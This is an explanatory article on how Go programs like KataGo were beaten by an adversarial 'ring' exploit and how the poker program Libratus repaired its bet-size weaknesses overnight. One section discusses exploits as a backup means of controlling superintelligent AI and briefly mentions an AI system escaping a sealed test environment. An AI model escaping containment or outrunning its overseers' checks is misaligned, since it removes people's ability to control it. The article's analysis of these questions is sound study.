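# AI systems that repair exploited weaknesses during a contest

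## Why does it matter whether an exploited AI can change during a contest?

The best computer programs for Go and two-player poker have beaten the strongest human professionals. But an opponent who finds a flaw in a strong program can sometimes beat it repeatedly, even while playing worse than it does in every other respect. How long the losses continue depends partly on whether the program changes after they begin. Two contests, one at Go and one at poker, differed in whether the program changed.

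In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and each tries to surround territory and capture the other's stones. In early 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won fourteen of fifteen games against KataGo, the strongest Go program open to the public, according to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's *David beats Go-liath*. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) had described a program trained solely to beat KataGo, and Pelrine, a member of the team, had learned a trick by studying its games. The player gets KataGo to join its stones in a large ring, then slowly surrounds the ring while making distracting moves elsewhere. Pelrine thought a human opponent would find this "easy to spot", according to PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI in possibly the most complex board game ever*. The same trick also beat Leela Zero, another Go program.

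In the January 2017 poker match, Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, played four professionals for 20 days at heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player game in which a player can bet any amount up to all of their chips. TribLive's *How a pokerbot beat four of the best players in the world* describes how the professionals spent hours each night searching the day's hands for weaknesses. Meanwhile, a supercomputer revised the program's strategy where their play had exposed it. After 120,000 hands, Libratus led by $1,766,250 in chips, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. Libratus might have won without the revisions, so the result alone does not show how much they mattered. But a trick that worked one day could fail the next, a difficulty Pelrine did not have.

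### Exploits, blind spots and frozen weights

An *exploit* is a repeatable way of making a system fail because of a flaw in that system, not because the opponent is stronger overall. The attacking program that Wang and colleagues trained beats KataGo, which beats human professionals, but the program is clearly not stronger overall, because human amateurs beat it. KataGo's developer, David Wu, is quoted in Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* (2024) as saying that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

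Many exploits rely on a *blind spot*, a class of situations that a system misjudges without detecting the error. KataGo estimates its chance of winning as it plays. Wang and colleagues found that in games it lost to the ring trick, this estimate typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and often collapsed only one move before the capture. Because the program rated its position as safe, nothing prompted it to defend the ring.

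Wu proposed an explanation in the forum discussion *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. A group of stones survives as long as it has liberties (empty points next to it). KataGo's neural network passes information across the board from each point to its neighbours, and Wu suspects that it counts liberties by adding up partial totals along the group. This method works on a branching group, but on a ring the totals can keep circulating, so that the network counts the same liberties two or three times. Wu gave this explanation a more than 70% chance of being broadly right, and added that large rings of the dangerous kind probably occur in fewer than 0.1% of ordinary games, too few for training to correct the error. The claim about rarity has held up better than the claim about the network's design, because Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, found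 the same blind spot in a Go program built on a quite different kind of network.

The *weights* of a neural network are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it responds to a given input. Most systems run with *frozen weights*, which do not change during use. Wang and colleagues assumed an opponent that follows a fixed policy, as is common when a company or developer trains a model once and then releases it, and they trained their attacking program against an unchanging copy. Pelrine therefore faced the same network in the fifteenth game as in the first.

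### Four times at which a system can change

An AI system can still change in some ways while its weights are frozen. A system's behaviour can change within a single move, during a session, between sessions, or when a new version replaces it, and each kind of change can repair different weaknesses.

Before each move, KataGo searches possible continuations, which can lead it to a better move than the one its network first prefers. Go programmers measure this effort in *visits*, the number of positions examined before each move. One participant in the discussion with Wu therefore objected to calling such a program fixed, since search would find the right move given unlimited time. In practice, time is limited. Wang and colleagues let KataGo make 10 million visits per move, which takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware, and their attacking program still won 72% of 50 games. Search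 did lower the attacker's success rate, but what KataGo finds by searching in one game does not alter its network's weights for the next.

Poker offers a more favourable case. Before play, Libratus computed a *blueprint strategy* for a simplified version of the game. In the later stages of a hand, it calculated a more exact strategy on the spot. Brown and Sandholm's paper *Libratus* lists this live calculation as a separate module from the blueprint. The professionals began to bet more aggressively early in the hand, which Tuomas Sandholm, one of the program's two developers, thought they did to avoid the endgame. An AI that recalculates within a move can thus protect one part of a game while opponents shift their efforts to another.

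Over a session, the change comes from memory. A person remembers losing to a trick, but a Go program like KataGo carries no such memory from one game to the next. A language model, a program that generates text, can use earlier parts of a conversation even though its weights stay fixed. People disagree about whether this counts as learning. In *Human beats SOTA Go AI by learning an adversarial policy*, a forum thread on Pelrine's wins, one participant wanted to reserve the word for changes to the weights and suggested that earlier text only points the model to a task it can already do. In practice, an opponent cares whether the exploit stops working and whether it works again as soon as a new conversation begins.

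Between sessions, a system has time to retrain a network or recompute part of its strategy, as Libratus did overnight. These revisions also count as *online adaptation*, which means any change in a system's behaviour made during a contest in response to what has happened in it. Whether a change counts depends on the length of the contest, since a night's computing fits within a 20-day match but not within a single game of Go.

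A new version is the slowest route and can bring the largest change. After the ring trick became known, KataGo's training run began starting a fraction of one percent of its practice games from positions with rings already on the board. Two months later, Wu reported that the networks' evaluations of many of these positions had changed dramatically and that each new network was still improving on the last, though some kinds of ring were proving harder to learn than others. A professional player could presumably have adapted faster, learning from a loss to the trick the same evening.

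### What the two sides make of it

The argument from frozen weights rests on that comparison with people. gjm, a participant in the thread on Pelrine's wins, argued that a program learns something that works most of the time but falls short of the real concept. A human caught out once or twice would conclude that they had misunderstood and try to work out what went wrong, but a program "doesn't have that sort of metacognition" (the ability to notice and examine one's own errors of thought), so opponents can keep using the same exploit against it. gjm was very cautious about extending the point beyond Go, but suggested that language models may often show the same pattern. Another participant based the contrast on memory alone, writing that human experts remember a defeat or hear about it, while for an AI the losing "will keep happening until it's retrained in some way".

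The thread's opening post argued that no known method could protect an AI against such a strategy unless the AI played many games against it, and that an attacker could then find another strategy. It added that a Go professional, by contrast, "probably wouldn't fall for it twice". The post took this difference as some evidence that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, lacks something important that human intelligence has.

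Others in the thread thought the comparison unfair, because the attacking program could practise against a copy of KataGo for as long as it needed, and nobody can do that to a person. One participant suggested that someone who could travel back in time and replay a professional millions of times might find a mistake the professional reliably makes. Another pointed out that people in abusive relationships may suffer the same manipulation repeatedly without adapting to it. These objections weaken the claim that blind spots are unique to machines, but they leave the claim about repair largely intact, at least for Go. A professional who remembers the earlier game can respond after one loss, while KataGo needed new training.

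If AI systems stay exploitable in this way, people might hope to keep some control over even very capable ones. A participant in the thread expected the first superintelligent systems to have several such weaknesses, which could serve as a backup means of control. The writer Gwern Branwen rejected a similarly hopeful reading in another discussion of the Go work in 2023. Branwen argued that a trusted system that its developer has tested and released is a fixed target, which an attacker can probe until something works. An agent that improves itself would keep training new and larger versions, each mostly immune to the old exploit. Branwen asked how anyone would get such agents to "hold still long enough" to copy them and run a slow, expensive attack. On this view, the weakness that Pelrine used exists in systems people control but could be missing from the ones they would most need to stop.

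The two positions are compatible because gjm describes a released program whose weights are frozen, while Branwen describes an agent that keeps training. A fixed target helps an attacker both to find an exploit and to use it again. The search for the ring trick took the equivalent of 2,223 days on a single graphics processor, all against copies of KataGo that did not learn from the games. Using the trick afterwards took much less. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without a copy of that bot to practise on.

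This second fact counts against Branwen's argument, because an exploit found on an available system may also work on an unavailable one with the same blind spot. The evidence also only partly supports the premise that new versions become mostly immune. Later KataGo networks withstood the original attacking program, but Wang and colleagues restored much of its success by training it further. They needed a copy of a newer network for this, which is the kind of access Branwen expects attackers to lack. Tseng and colleagues mention a Go program that learns while an attacker is learning to beat it as a possible future defence, but they did not test one.

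### Finding rates and repair times

Four quantities are useful for discussing whether a changing system can keep ahead of its opponents. They are the rate at which opponents find weaknesses, the time a *repair* takes, the share of related weaknesses each repair closes, and the damage opponents do before the repair arrives. A repair is a change that stops a known exploit from working, whether or not it stops variants of it. Repair time is measured from the discovery of the weakness until the exploit stops working, because it makes no difference to an opponent whether the system repaired itself or an engineer did the work.

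The first two quantities combine in a simple way. John Little proved a theorem about queues that applies equally to customers in a bank and to flaws awaiting repair: in a steady state, the average number in the queue equals the average arrival rate multiplied by the average time each one spends there. For known, unrepaired weaknesses this gives

open weaknesses = finds per day × days per repair.

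Suppose that opponents find one weakness every two days. If each repair takes one day, an average of 0.5 weaknesses are open at any time. If each repair takes 60 days, the average is 30, even though the opponents are no more skilled. If each open weakness costs $1,000 a day, the average daily loss is $500 with one-day repairs and $30,000 with 60-day repairs.

The formula applies only in a steady state, which a short contest may never reach. In a 20-day match with 60-day repairs, opponents would find ten weaknesses, and all ten would be unrepaired at the end. A steady state is also impossible if opponents find weaknesses faster than anyone can repair them. Libratus's developers had it repair the three most important weaknesses each night, so the backlog would have kept growing if opponents had found four new ones every day.

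The share of related weaknesses that each repair closes affects how many weaknesses opponents can still find. If each repair removes half of the remaining weaknesses in a family of similar ones, five repairs leave about 3% of the family. If each removes only a tenth, five repairs leave 59%, and opponents can keep finding variants for a long time, even if the system fixes each one within a day.

Averages of this kind suit poker, where a weakness loses some chips per hand and a match lasts thousands of hands. They don't describe contests that a single exploit can decide. A game of Go is lost once one large ring of stones is captured, and Branwen's example was an AI system escaping from a sealed test environment, which it may need to do only once. In such contests, the outcome depends on whether an opponent finds any weakness before the end. If an opponent finds weaknesses at random at an average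 rate of 0.5 per day, and the first is decisive, the chance of this is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39%, in a one-day contest and over 99% in a ten-day contest. Faster repair doesn't lower that chance, because the first weakness found has already decided the contest. Only a lower finding rate would help, which requires someone to close weaknesses before an opponent finds them.

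## What did Libratus repair between sessions, and how?

Libratus won its January 2017 match at Rivers Casino in Pittsburgh over 20 consecutive days, which gave both sides 19 nights to work on what the play had revealed. Its four opponents, Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou, were professionals who specialized in two-player no-limit hold'em. Les and Kim had been on the team that beat Claudico, an earlier Carnegie Mellon program, at the same casino in 2015.

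The chips had no cash value, but the four players competed for shares of a $200,000 prize pool. As Brown and Sandholm explain in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, each player was guaranteed $20,000, and the other $120,000 was divided according to how far each finished ahead of the worst performer among them. This gave them a reason to keep trying even if the whole team was losing. They cooperated heavily and coordinated their tests of different bet sizes, even though the prize structure gave them a reason to keep discoveries from one another. They also chose to play every day, which left the program as little time as possible for repairs. To reduce the effect of luck, the organisers used each deal twice, so that the cards one professional held against Libratus went to Libratus in its game against another.

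A hand of hold'em has up to four rounds of betting. Each player receives two private cards before the first round. The dealer turns up three shared cards before the second round, a fourth before the third and a fifth before the last. A player facing a bet can fold (give up the pot, which holds the chips bet so far), call (match the bet) or raise (increase it). Both players started every hand with 20,000 chips. Before the cards were played, one had to bet 50 chips and the other 100, a bet called the big blind. A raise could be any whole number of chips above a minimum, so the professionals looked for sizes that the program handled badly.

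Libratus had three modules, which worked at different times: one before the match, one during each hand and one mainly overnight.

### The blueprint strategy

Two-player no-limit hold'em has about 10^161 decision points, far too many for any computer to solve. The first module therefore solved a simplified game with about 10^12. Part of the reduction came from an *action abstraction*, a limited list of bet sizes that stands in for the nearly 20,000 possible ones. Most were simple fractions or multiples of the pot that earlier poker programs had often used, but an optimisation algorithm chose some of the sizes for the start of a hand. The simplified game included more bet sizes for the opponent than for Libratus, to reduce errors when an opponent bets an amount not on the list.

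The rest of the saving came from treating similar card combinations as identical. For the third betting round, the program sorted 55 million possible combinations into 2.5 million groups, and for the fourth it sorted 2.4 billion into 1.25 million. It did no grouping in the first two rounds, so the resulting blueprint strategy was detailed early in a hand and rough later.

Libratus computed it by playing simulated hands against itself. For every action in every situation, the program kept a running total of how much better that action would have done than the strategy in use at the time. This total is called the action's *regret*. In each simulated hand, one side tried every action in turn while the other picked its actions at random, using the probabilities in its current strategy. The program then updated the regrets and gave actions with higher regret a higher probability.

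Suppose the regrets in some situation are 30 for calling, 10 for raising and −20 for folding. The most common rule ignores negative regrets and divides the probability in proportion to the positive ones, so the program calls 75% of the time and raises 25%. If calling would win 4 chips in the next simulated hand, raising 8 and folding none, the average weighted by the current probabilities is 5 chips. The program adds each action's difference from this average to its regret, which gives 29 for calling, 13 for raising and −25 for folding. It now calls 69% of the time and raises 31%. The procedure needs no human games, and Libratus had none to learn from. Its developers made the procedure about three times as fast by having it usually skip actions with very negative regret.

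The average of the strategies this process goes through tends towards a Nash equilibrium of the simplified game. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, someone who plays an equilibrium strategy "cannot lose in expectation", as Sandholm and Brown wrote in *Science AMA Series* (2017), a public question-and-answer session. A strategy's *exploitability* is how much more it loses to a worst-case opponent than an equilibrium strategy would. Libratus's blueprint was close to an equilibrium only for the simplified game, so it could still be exploitable in the real one.

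### Recalculating during a hand

From the third betting round onwards, the second module replaced the blueprint with a more detailed strategy calculated during play. Such calculation is harder in poker than in chess, where a program can analyse the current position without considering how the game reached it. The best way to play the rest of a poker hand depends on what cards the opponent is likely to hold, which in turn depends on how both sides play other parts of the game.

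Ganzfried (2015), in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em*, illustrates the difficulty with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which one player chooses first and the other then chooses without seeing that choice. If the first player picks each option a third of the time, every reply earns zero on average. A program that solved only the second player's part could therefore settle on always choosing rock, which would lose every time if the first player switched to always choosing paper.

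To guard against this, Libratus let the simulated opponent choose, for each pair of cards it might hold, between playing on against the new strategy and taking a payment equal to that hand's estimated value under the blueprint. If the new strategy made a hand much more profitable than before, the opponent would play on with that hand, and the calculation would detect the gain. Brown and Sandholm proved that if the estimated values are wrong by at most Δ, the exploitability of the whole strategy is at most 2Δ higher than the lowest anyone could achieve by changing the strategy only in those parts of the game.

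Tests on small versions of poker showed that this method is safer than assuming the opponent follows the blueprint. In one version with two betting rounds, the safe method cut exploitability from 41.3 to 9.84 thousandths of a big blind per hand, while the riskier method raised it to 397. But in a three-round version, the two methods did almost equally well. Libratus used the riskier method once in a hand, on first reaching the third round, because it required less stored information. It used the safe method for every later calculation in the hand.

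Each time the opponent bet in these later rounds, Libratus solved the rest of the hand again with that exact bet included. This solved most of the problem of *off-tree bets*, which are bet sizes that an opponent uses but the action abstraction lacks. In another small test game, Brown and Sandholm left one of three possible bet sizes out of the program's list. Exploitability was 1,465 thousandths of a big blind per hand when the program used the best available rule for rounding the missing size to a listed one, and 119 when it recalculated after each bet. Libratus also changed its own bet sizes by up to 8% from hand to hand so that its opponents had to keep adjusting.

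The first two rounds lacked this protection. So much of the hand remained to be played that a live calculation would have had to group cards together, and the result would probably have been no better than the blueprint. Libratus therefore usually followed the blueprint there, rounding any bet size not on its list to a nearby one that was.

### How a missing bet size becomes a weakness

Ganzfried (2022), in *Observable Perfect Equilibrium*, analyses a very small poker game, with a single bet, that shows how rounding can cost money. The pot contains 1 unit. One player, the bettor, is equally likely to hold a certain winner or a certain loser, and knows which. The bettor can bet some amount x or nothing, and the other player, the caller, can only call or fold.

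A bluff (a bet with a losing hand) wins the pot if the caller folds and loses x if the caller calls. If c is the probability of a call, bluffing breaks even when

(1 − c) × 1 = c × x, or c = 1/(1 + x).

The caller should therefore call a bet of 1 pot 50% of the time and a bet of 1.4 pots 41.7% of the time. Suppose the rules allow bets of up to 1.4 pots, and the caller is a program whose list of bets includes 1 pot but not 1.4. It treats the larger bet as the smaller one and calls 50% of the time. A bettor with a hand that is certain to win then earns an average of 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.70 pots on top of the existing pot, compared with 0.58 if the program called at the correct rate.

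A bluff of 1.4 pots loses 0.2 pots on average against this program, so an opponent who has spotted the error bets 1.4 pots with winning hands and gives up with losing ones. Winning hands come up half the time, so the opponent gains about 0.058 pots per hand compared with correct play on both sides. This is the program's exploitability if it responds correctly to all other bet sizes.

Rounding a bet up helps bluffers. If the program treats a bet of 0.7 pots as 1 pot, it calls 50% of the time when it should call 58.8%, and each bluff earns an average of 0.15 pots.

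Some rounding errors are harmless, though. Ganzfried shows that when the rules allow bets larger than x, the caller can safely call a bet of x somewhat more often than 1/(1 + x). If bets of up to 3 pots were allowed in the example, calling 1.4 pots half the time would still be safe, because a bettor with a certain winner could already earn 0.75 pots by betting 3. Calling less often than 1/(1 + x) is not safe, because it makes bluffing profitable whatever other bets are allowed.

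Rounding at random can remove the error entirely in this small game. Schnizlein, Bowling and Szafron (2009), in *Probabilistic state translation in extensive games with large action sets*, found that always rounding to the closest size could make a player very exploitable, and proposed choosing between listed sizes with certain probabilities. Ganzfried and Sandholm, in *Action Translation in Extensive-Form Games with Large Action Spaces*, later proposed a rule for those probabilities, which Claudico used. If x lies between the listed sizes A and B, the probability of rounding down to A is

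f(x) = (B − x)(1 + A) / ((B − A)(1 + x)).

If the list contains 1 pot and 2 pots, this rule treats a bet of 1.4 pots as 1 pot half the time and as 2 pots the other half. The program then calls 50% of the time in the first case and 33.3% in the second, an average of 41.7%, which is exactly the right frequency for a bet of 1.4 pots.

But a real hand continues after the call, and the program keeps using the wrong pot size. Ganzfried, who helped to build Claudico, describes a hand in which Claudico folded after putting in nearly 10,000 of its 20,000 chips. It had rounded down an earlier raise, so it looked up a strategy for having put in only about 7,000. Calling would have been profitable with about a 25% chance of winning, and Claudico had about a 33% chance against its opponent's actual hand. In another hand, the rounding rule treated a small raise as a call, which it had only about a 3% chance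 of doing, and Claudico later folded a strong hand after putting in about three quarters of its chips. Ganzfried thinks a better rounding rule would not have been enough, because any list of bet sizes short enough for the game to be solved leaves gaps between the sizes.

The professionals had exploited this in 2015. Les told Card Player, a poker magazine, that the team could repeat anything that worked because Claudico did not adjust. He said that when they found bet sizes that confused it, they made "weird bet sizes all over the place".

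Libratus's early gaps were much smaller than the one in the example, because its list of bet sizes for the first two rounds was dense. Brown told Pempus in an interview for *Poker Bot That Dominated Humans In Heads-Up Could Soon Win At Six-Max* that Libratus knew how to answer opening raises to 2, 2.5 and 3 times the big blind, so it would round a raise to 2.75 up to 3. In the one-bet game, a rounding error of about this relative size loses far less than the earlier one. Treating a bet of 1.1 pots as 1 pot gives a bettor who is certain to win an extra 0.026 pots, compared with 0.117 for the bet of 1.4.

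Even so, Brown said the opening sizes turned out to be "a fairly substantial hole", although the developers had not expected them to matter much. One likely reason is that opening raises are so common that a small error can recur in thousands of hands. Rounding also made Libratus's estimates of what the rest of the hand was worth slightly inaccurate, which affected later play because the live calculations relied on those estimates.

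### From a day's bets to a new response

The third module, the self-improver, added missing bet sizes to the blueprint. The game was far too large for the developers to add every size before the match, so they used the opponents' bets to choose which sizes were worth the computing time.

After each day's play, the program collected the bet sizes that the four professionals had used in the first betting round. (Brown also mentioned the second round in the interview, but the published description covers only the first.) It then selected three sizes to work on, because the available computing power was enough to calculate good responses to about that many in 24 hours.

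For two of the three, the program scored every gap between neighbouring sizes on its list. Each off-tree bet raised the score of the gap it fell in by its distance from the nearer of the two sizes. With sizes measured in pots, a hundred bets of 1.1 would add 10 points to the gap between 1 and 2, while thirty bets of 2.5 would add 15 points to the gap between 2 and 3. The gap between 2 and 3 would come first despite having far fewer bets, because rounding distorted each of them more.

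The program then chose a new size inside each of the two highest-scoring gaps. It did not simply copy a bet that the professionals had made. For a gap between A and B, it added

(A + B + 2AB) / (A + B + 2).

This is the size that Ganzfried and Sandholm's rule would round up or down with equal probability. Between 1 and 2 pots it is 1.4 pots, the bet in the worked example, and between 2 and 3 pots it is about 2.43. For the third repair, the program just took the bet size its opponents had used most often that day.

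Overnight, a supercomputer calculated how to play after each of the three bets, working on them in parallel with 196 machines assigned to each. The method resembled the one Libratus used during hands, but it had hours to run instead of seconds. By morning, the program had added to the blueprint only the calculations that had converged, meaning that further computing was no longer changing the answer much. Brown and Sandholm note that Libratus then used the new response for nearby bets as well as for the exact size. A professional who had been exploiting a weakness by raising to 2.75 times the big blind could not exploit it again by raising to 2.74 times.

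The self-improver used about as much computing as all the calculation during live play, and about half as much as the blueprint. At three bet sizes a night, Libratus could add 57 over the 19 nights between sessions if every calculation converged. Brown and Sandholm published the rules for choosing the sizes but didn't list what Libratus added each night, so readers can't use their account to match individual repairs to changes in the score.

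### Repairs with and without a default bet

When calculating its responses, the program also assumed different things about the opponent for the two bet sizes that came from gaps than for the one that came from the most common bet.

Suppose the program must compute a response to a raise to 2.75 times the big blind. If that is the only raise size in its model of the game, the modeled opponent has to use it for every hand worth raising. A real player might raise to 2.75 with only some of those hands and to 3 with the rest. The program's response could then be badly wrong, because the right response depends on which hands the raiser is likely to hold.

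For the two sizes that came from gaps, the program dealt with this by also including a default bet that was already common in the blueprint. The opponent in the model could divide their hands between the two bets, so the program did not have to treat every raise as a raise to 2.75. After the calculation, Libratus kept the response to the new bet and discarded the response to the default, for which it already had a better one.

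These repairs still relied on an assumption about the opponent's earlier play. The first action of a hand has no earlier play, so the developers could put a theoretical limit on exploitability there. They had no such guarantee later in the first round, although tests generally showed low exploitability.

For the day's most common bet, the program left the default out. The modeled opponent could bet that size or, where the rules allowed, fold, check (decline to bet) or call, but could not choose another raise. Brown and Sandholm acknowledge that this version is riskier and could count as exploiting the opponent. It produces a strategy that works better against someone who always uses that size but worse against anyone else.

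As a safeguard, Libratus used a response of this kind only against an opponent who had bet that exact size the last eight times they bet in the same situation. The professionals changed their bet sizes almost every day to stop Libratus from preparing for them, so few ever met this condition and Libratus rarely used such responses. The repairs with a default bet were harder to avoid by changing sizes, because they applied to any opponent and to a range of similar bets. By the end of the match, Libratus was using strategies from these repairs in roughly half of its hands.

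### Limits of the self-improver

Libratus selected bets for repair based on how often the professionals used them and how far they were from a listed size, not how many chips it lost to them. It could therefore repair its response to a common bet that was costing the professionals money before its response to a rarer one that was winning. These selection rules do not support the description in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, which said Libratus had "constantly evaluated the success of its strategies" and changed them when they were not productive. The name "self-improver" similarly suggests a program that learns how its opponents think or works out why it is losing.

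Choosing repairs based on results would have been difficult, because poker results depend so much on luck. According to Brown, the professionals re-raised with 80% of their hands one day because their records suggested that Libratus was weak against a particular bet size. Brown thought the weakness was just noise in the data. A program that chose its repairs based on recent losses could make the same mistake, but whether a bet size is missing doesn't depend on who is winning.

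Libratus could repair only one type of weakness, however. If it had played badly against a raise to exactly 3 times the big blind, a size already on its list, no number of losses would have led to a repair, because the raise's distance from the list would have been zero. The self-improver also did not change the program's algorithms or its rounding method. The developers did not adjust its play by hand either. Brown told Pempus, for example, that they never instructed it to fold or re-raise more often.

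Libratus did not model its opponents either, apart from the check on their last eight bets. Both sides received a record of each day's hands that included the cards the other side had folded, but Sandholm and Brown said the program never looked at its opponents' cards. By agreement, it also ignored how long its opponents took to act, although the humans could draw conclusions from its timing. Most game-playing programs that learn from opponents look for mistakes to exploit. Spice reports in *Carnegie Mellon Reveals Inner Workings of Victorious AI* (2017) that Sandholm considered this risky because an opponent can change strategy in response.

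The repairs did not depend on mistakes by particular players, so they could work against anyone, and Sandholm calls them "universal" in *Super-Human AI for Strategic Reasoning*. All four professionals played against copies of the same version of Libratus, which shared a common blueprint, so a bet size that one of them tested on Monday could lead to a better response against all of them on Tuesday. The professionals also shared what they found with each other every evening.

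## Did the repairs decide the Libratus match?

Libratus won by 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand, or about 14.7 chips, and finished ahead of each of the four professionals. Brown and Sandholm calculated a p-value of 0.0002, meaning that luck alone would produce so large a win about once in 5,000 matches. They treated the hands as independent, which isn't quite right because both sides changed their play over the 20 days. Even so, nobody seriously disputes that Libratus was the better player.

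The popular explanation for the margin is that the professionals found weaknesses, nearly caught up, and then fell behind as the program repaired itself. Several people involved gave some version of it. Halfway through the match, *CMU Artificial Intelligence Is Tough Poker Player* (Spice and Allen, 2017) quoted Chou as saying that whenever the team found a weakness, the program "learns from us and the weakness disappears the next day". Brown told Pempus that the score turned around after the first week because of the overnight work on bet sizes.

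### The score over 20 days

The professionals lost 75,000 chips on the first day and were 150,000 behind after the second, according to Card Player. South China Morning Post's *The world's best poker bot is learning, now crushing humanity again* reported that big wins on days four and six cut the deficit to 51,000, and that Kim was personally 33,000 ahead. By the end of day ten, Libratus led by 677,000 and all four players were more than 100,000 down.

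Some published scores came with the number of hands played, which allows a rough check on whether Libratus improved. Card Player gave both figures for day five, Spice and Allen for day nine, and Card Player's *Poker Pros Now Losing By Nearly 1 Million Chips Against No-Limit Hold'em* for the morning of day 16. The last two columns are in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

| Days | Hands (approx.) | Libratus's gain in chips (approx.) | Gain per hand | Typical error from luck |
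|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 9,000 | 150,000 | 167 | ±146 |
| 3–5 | 14,000 | 9,000 | 6 | ±117 |
| 6–9 | 26,000 | 300,000 | 114 | ±86 |
| 10–15 | 41,000 | 541,000 | 133 | ±69 |
| 16–20 | 30,000 | 766,000 | 255 | ±80 |

The typical error is one standard error, calculated from the p-value, which implies a standard error of about 40 for the whole match. Libratus did best in the final stretch, as the popular explanation predicts, but its second-best stretch was the first two days, and it played the first day without any repairs. A program with a constant edge of 147 would produce results at least this uneven about half the time.

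The case for improvement looks stronger if the match is split at the end of day six, when the professionals were closest. Libratus won roughly 18 thousandths of a big blind per hand before that point and about 188 afterwards. Luck would produce a difference this large about one time in fifteen if the split had been chosen in advance, and more often if it was chosen because the score turned there. The scores are therefore consistent with either a large improvement or none.

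### Other explanations for the turn

The professionals changed their own play at the same time. *How an AI took down four world-class poker pros* (2017) reports that they agreed on the evening after day six to re-raise on every hand. This was apparently the plan that Brown thought was based on noise in their records. TechCentral.ie's *AI system beating human poker players at 20-day tournament* reported that Libratus led by 231,329 chips by day seven, so the professionals lost about 180,000 in a day. If Brown was right, a repair can't explain much of that loss, because the weakness the professionals were attacking did not exist. Les and Kim thought they had also been unlucky.

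Late in the match the professionals were tired and discouraged. Kim admitted making "a lot of big mistakes" on one of the last days, and the players planned to rush through the remaining hands because the gap was too large to close. Les called the constant losing "demoralizing" in TribLIVE's *No bluff supercomputer outwits humans in poker rematch*. Some of Libratus's 255 in the final stretch probably came from this. The supercomputing centre had also assigned more machines to the match since it began, according to Spice and Allen, so the program could have improved for reasons other than the added bet sizes.

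The players' observations are in some ways better evidence than the score, because the players were testing particular bets every day. Les said in *Ai poker tournament cmu libratus vs human losing* that the team had attacked specific vulnerabilities "relentlessly" in the early days and that these "slowly started to disappear". The gradual change fits Sandholm's statement to TribLive that large holes sometimes took more than one night to repair.

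The players could not always tell a repaired weakness from one they had imagined. Kim said that whenever they thought they had found a hole, either it had never existed or Libratus had patched it. Online, the four normally used software that displays statistics about an opponent, but they didn't have it in Pittsburgh. McAulay said they were never sure whether Libratus was folding less. Some of them suspected that it played differently against each of them, and others that it was adapting to their styles during play, but both theories were wrong.

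Libratus was also hard to study because it varied its bet sizes slightly at random from hand to hand, which involved no learning. Kim estimated in The Christian Science Monitor's *Bot makes poker pros fold* that it mixed perhaps 10 or 15 sizes, where most people use one or two. A pattern the players noted one evening could therefore be gone the next day even if the program's strategy had not changed.

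### How good was Libratus without repairs?

Brown and Sandholm's paper reports no match against people in which Libratus played without its overnight self-improver. It does report a test of the live calculation that involved no overnight repair. The opponent was Baby Tartanian8, the developers' previous program and the strongest before Libratus. Playing from the blueprint alone, Libratus lost by 8 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a margin of error of 15. With live calculation in the later rounds, it won by 63, with a margin of error of 28.

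Live calculation also made the program much harder to exploit. It removed more than 90% of the exploitability in the small test game with a missing bet size. In a three-round game where no sizes were missing, one recalculation before the last round cut exploitability from 346 to 72.6 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

A rough blueprint can support such accurate play because the live calculation takes mainly value estimates from it and works out the actual moves itself. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2017) gives an example from a two-round poker game small enough to solve. A simplified version, 0.02% the size of the full game, produced a strategy for one player that a perfect opponent could beat by 112 thousandths of a big blind per hand. But it put the game's value to the other player at 35 thousandths, close to the true value of 37.

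The later rounds were also where older programs had been weakest. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) gives results for Hyperborean, a leading program from 2014, against a tester that had access to its strategy and searched for profitable replies. When the tester could choose among 56 bet sizes in the second round only, Hyperborean lost 983 thousandths of a big blind per hand. When the tester had those sizes in the third and fourth rounds instead, Hyperborean lost 4,675. Folding every hand would lose 750. From the first day of the match, Libratus calculated its play live in those last two rounds, so the largest known source of weakness was mostly gone before the self-improver made any repairs.

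Libratus's developers have usually given the most credit to live calculation. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018), a later paper from the same group, calls repeated recalculation during a hand "the key breakthrough" behind superhuman play. Brown also told Pempus that the program's very large bets, balanced between strong hands and bluffs, were "key to its victory". In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), he recalls that strong players had long neglected such bets because they associated them with bad play. Libratus already had this part of its strategy before the match and did not learn it from the professionals.

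The repairs may still have been important. Baby Tartanian8 did not search for weaknesses, so beating it is weak evidence of how an unrepaired Libratus would have done against a determined opponent. Even the 983 that Hyperborean lost in the second round is more than six times Libratus's winning margin. The professionals would have gained far less than that, because Libratus had a much denser list of bet sizes and they had no copy of its strategy. But they had 20 days to exploit the gaps, and by the end Libratus was using repaired strategies in about half of its hands. Without repairs it might have won by 100, or by much less.

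Testing whether the repairs decided the match would have required playing it both with and without the self-improver, which the luck in poker makes very expensive. With scoring as noisy as in 2017, detecting a difference of 0.05 big blinds per hand would take about 600,000 hands with the self-improver and as many without it, equal to ten matches of the original length. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm (2019) also cited luck and cost as reasons for not measuring each new feature of their next program against people. They used a scoring method that cuts the variance (the spread due to luck) to about a ninth, which would make such a test more realistic today.

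### Claudico, Deep Blue and Pluribus

Claudico's 2015 match resembles a test of Libratus without repairs, because Claudico had no self-improver and two of its four opponents returned to play Libratus. Claudico lost by 732,713 chips over 80,000 hands, or about 0.092 big blinds per hand. Ganzfried reports that the loss was statistically significant at the 90% level but not at 95%.

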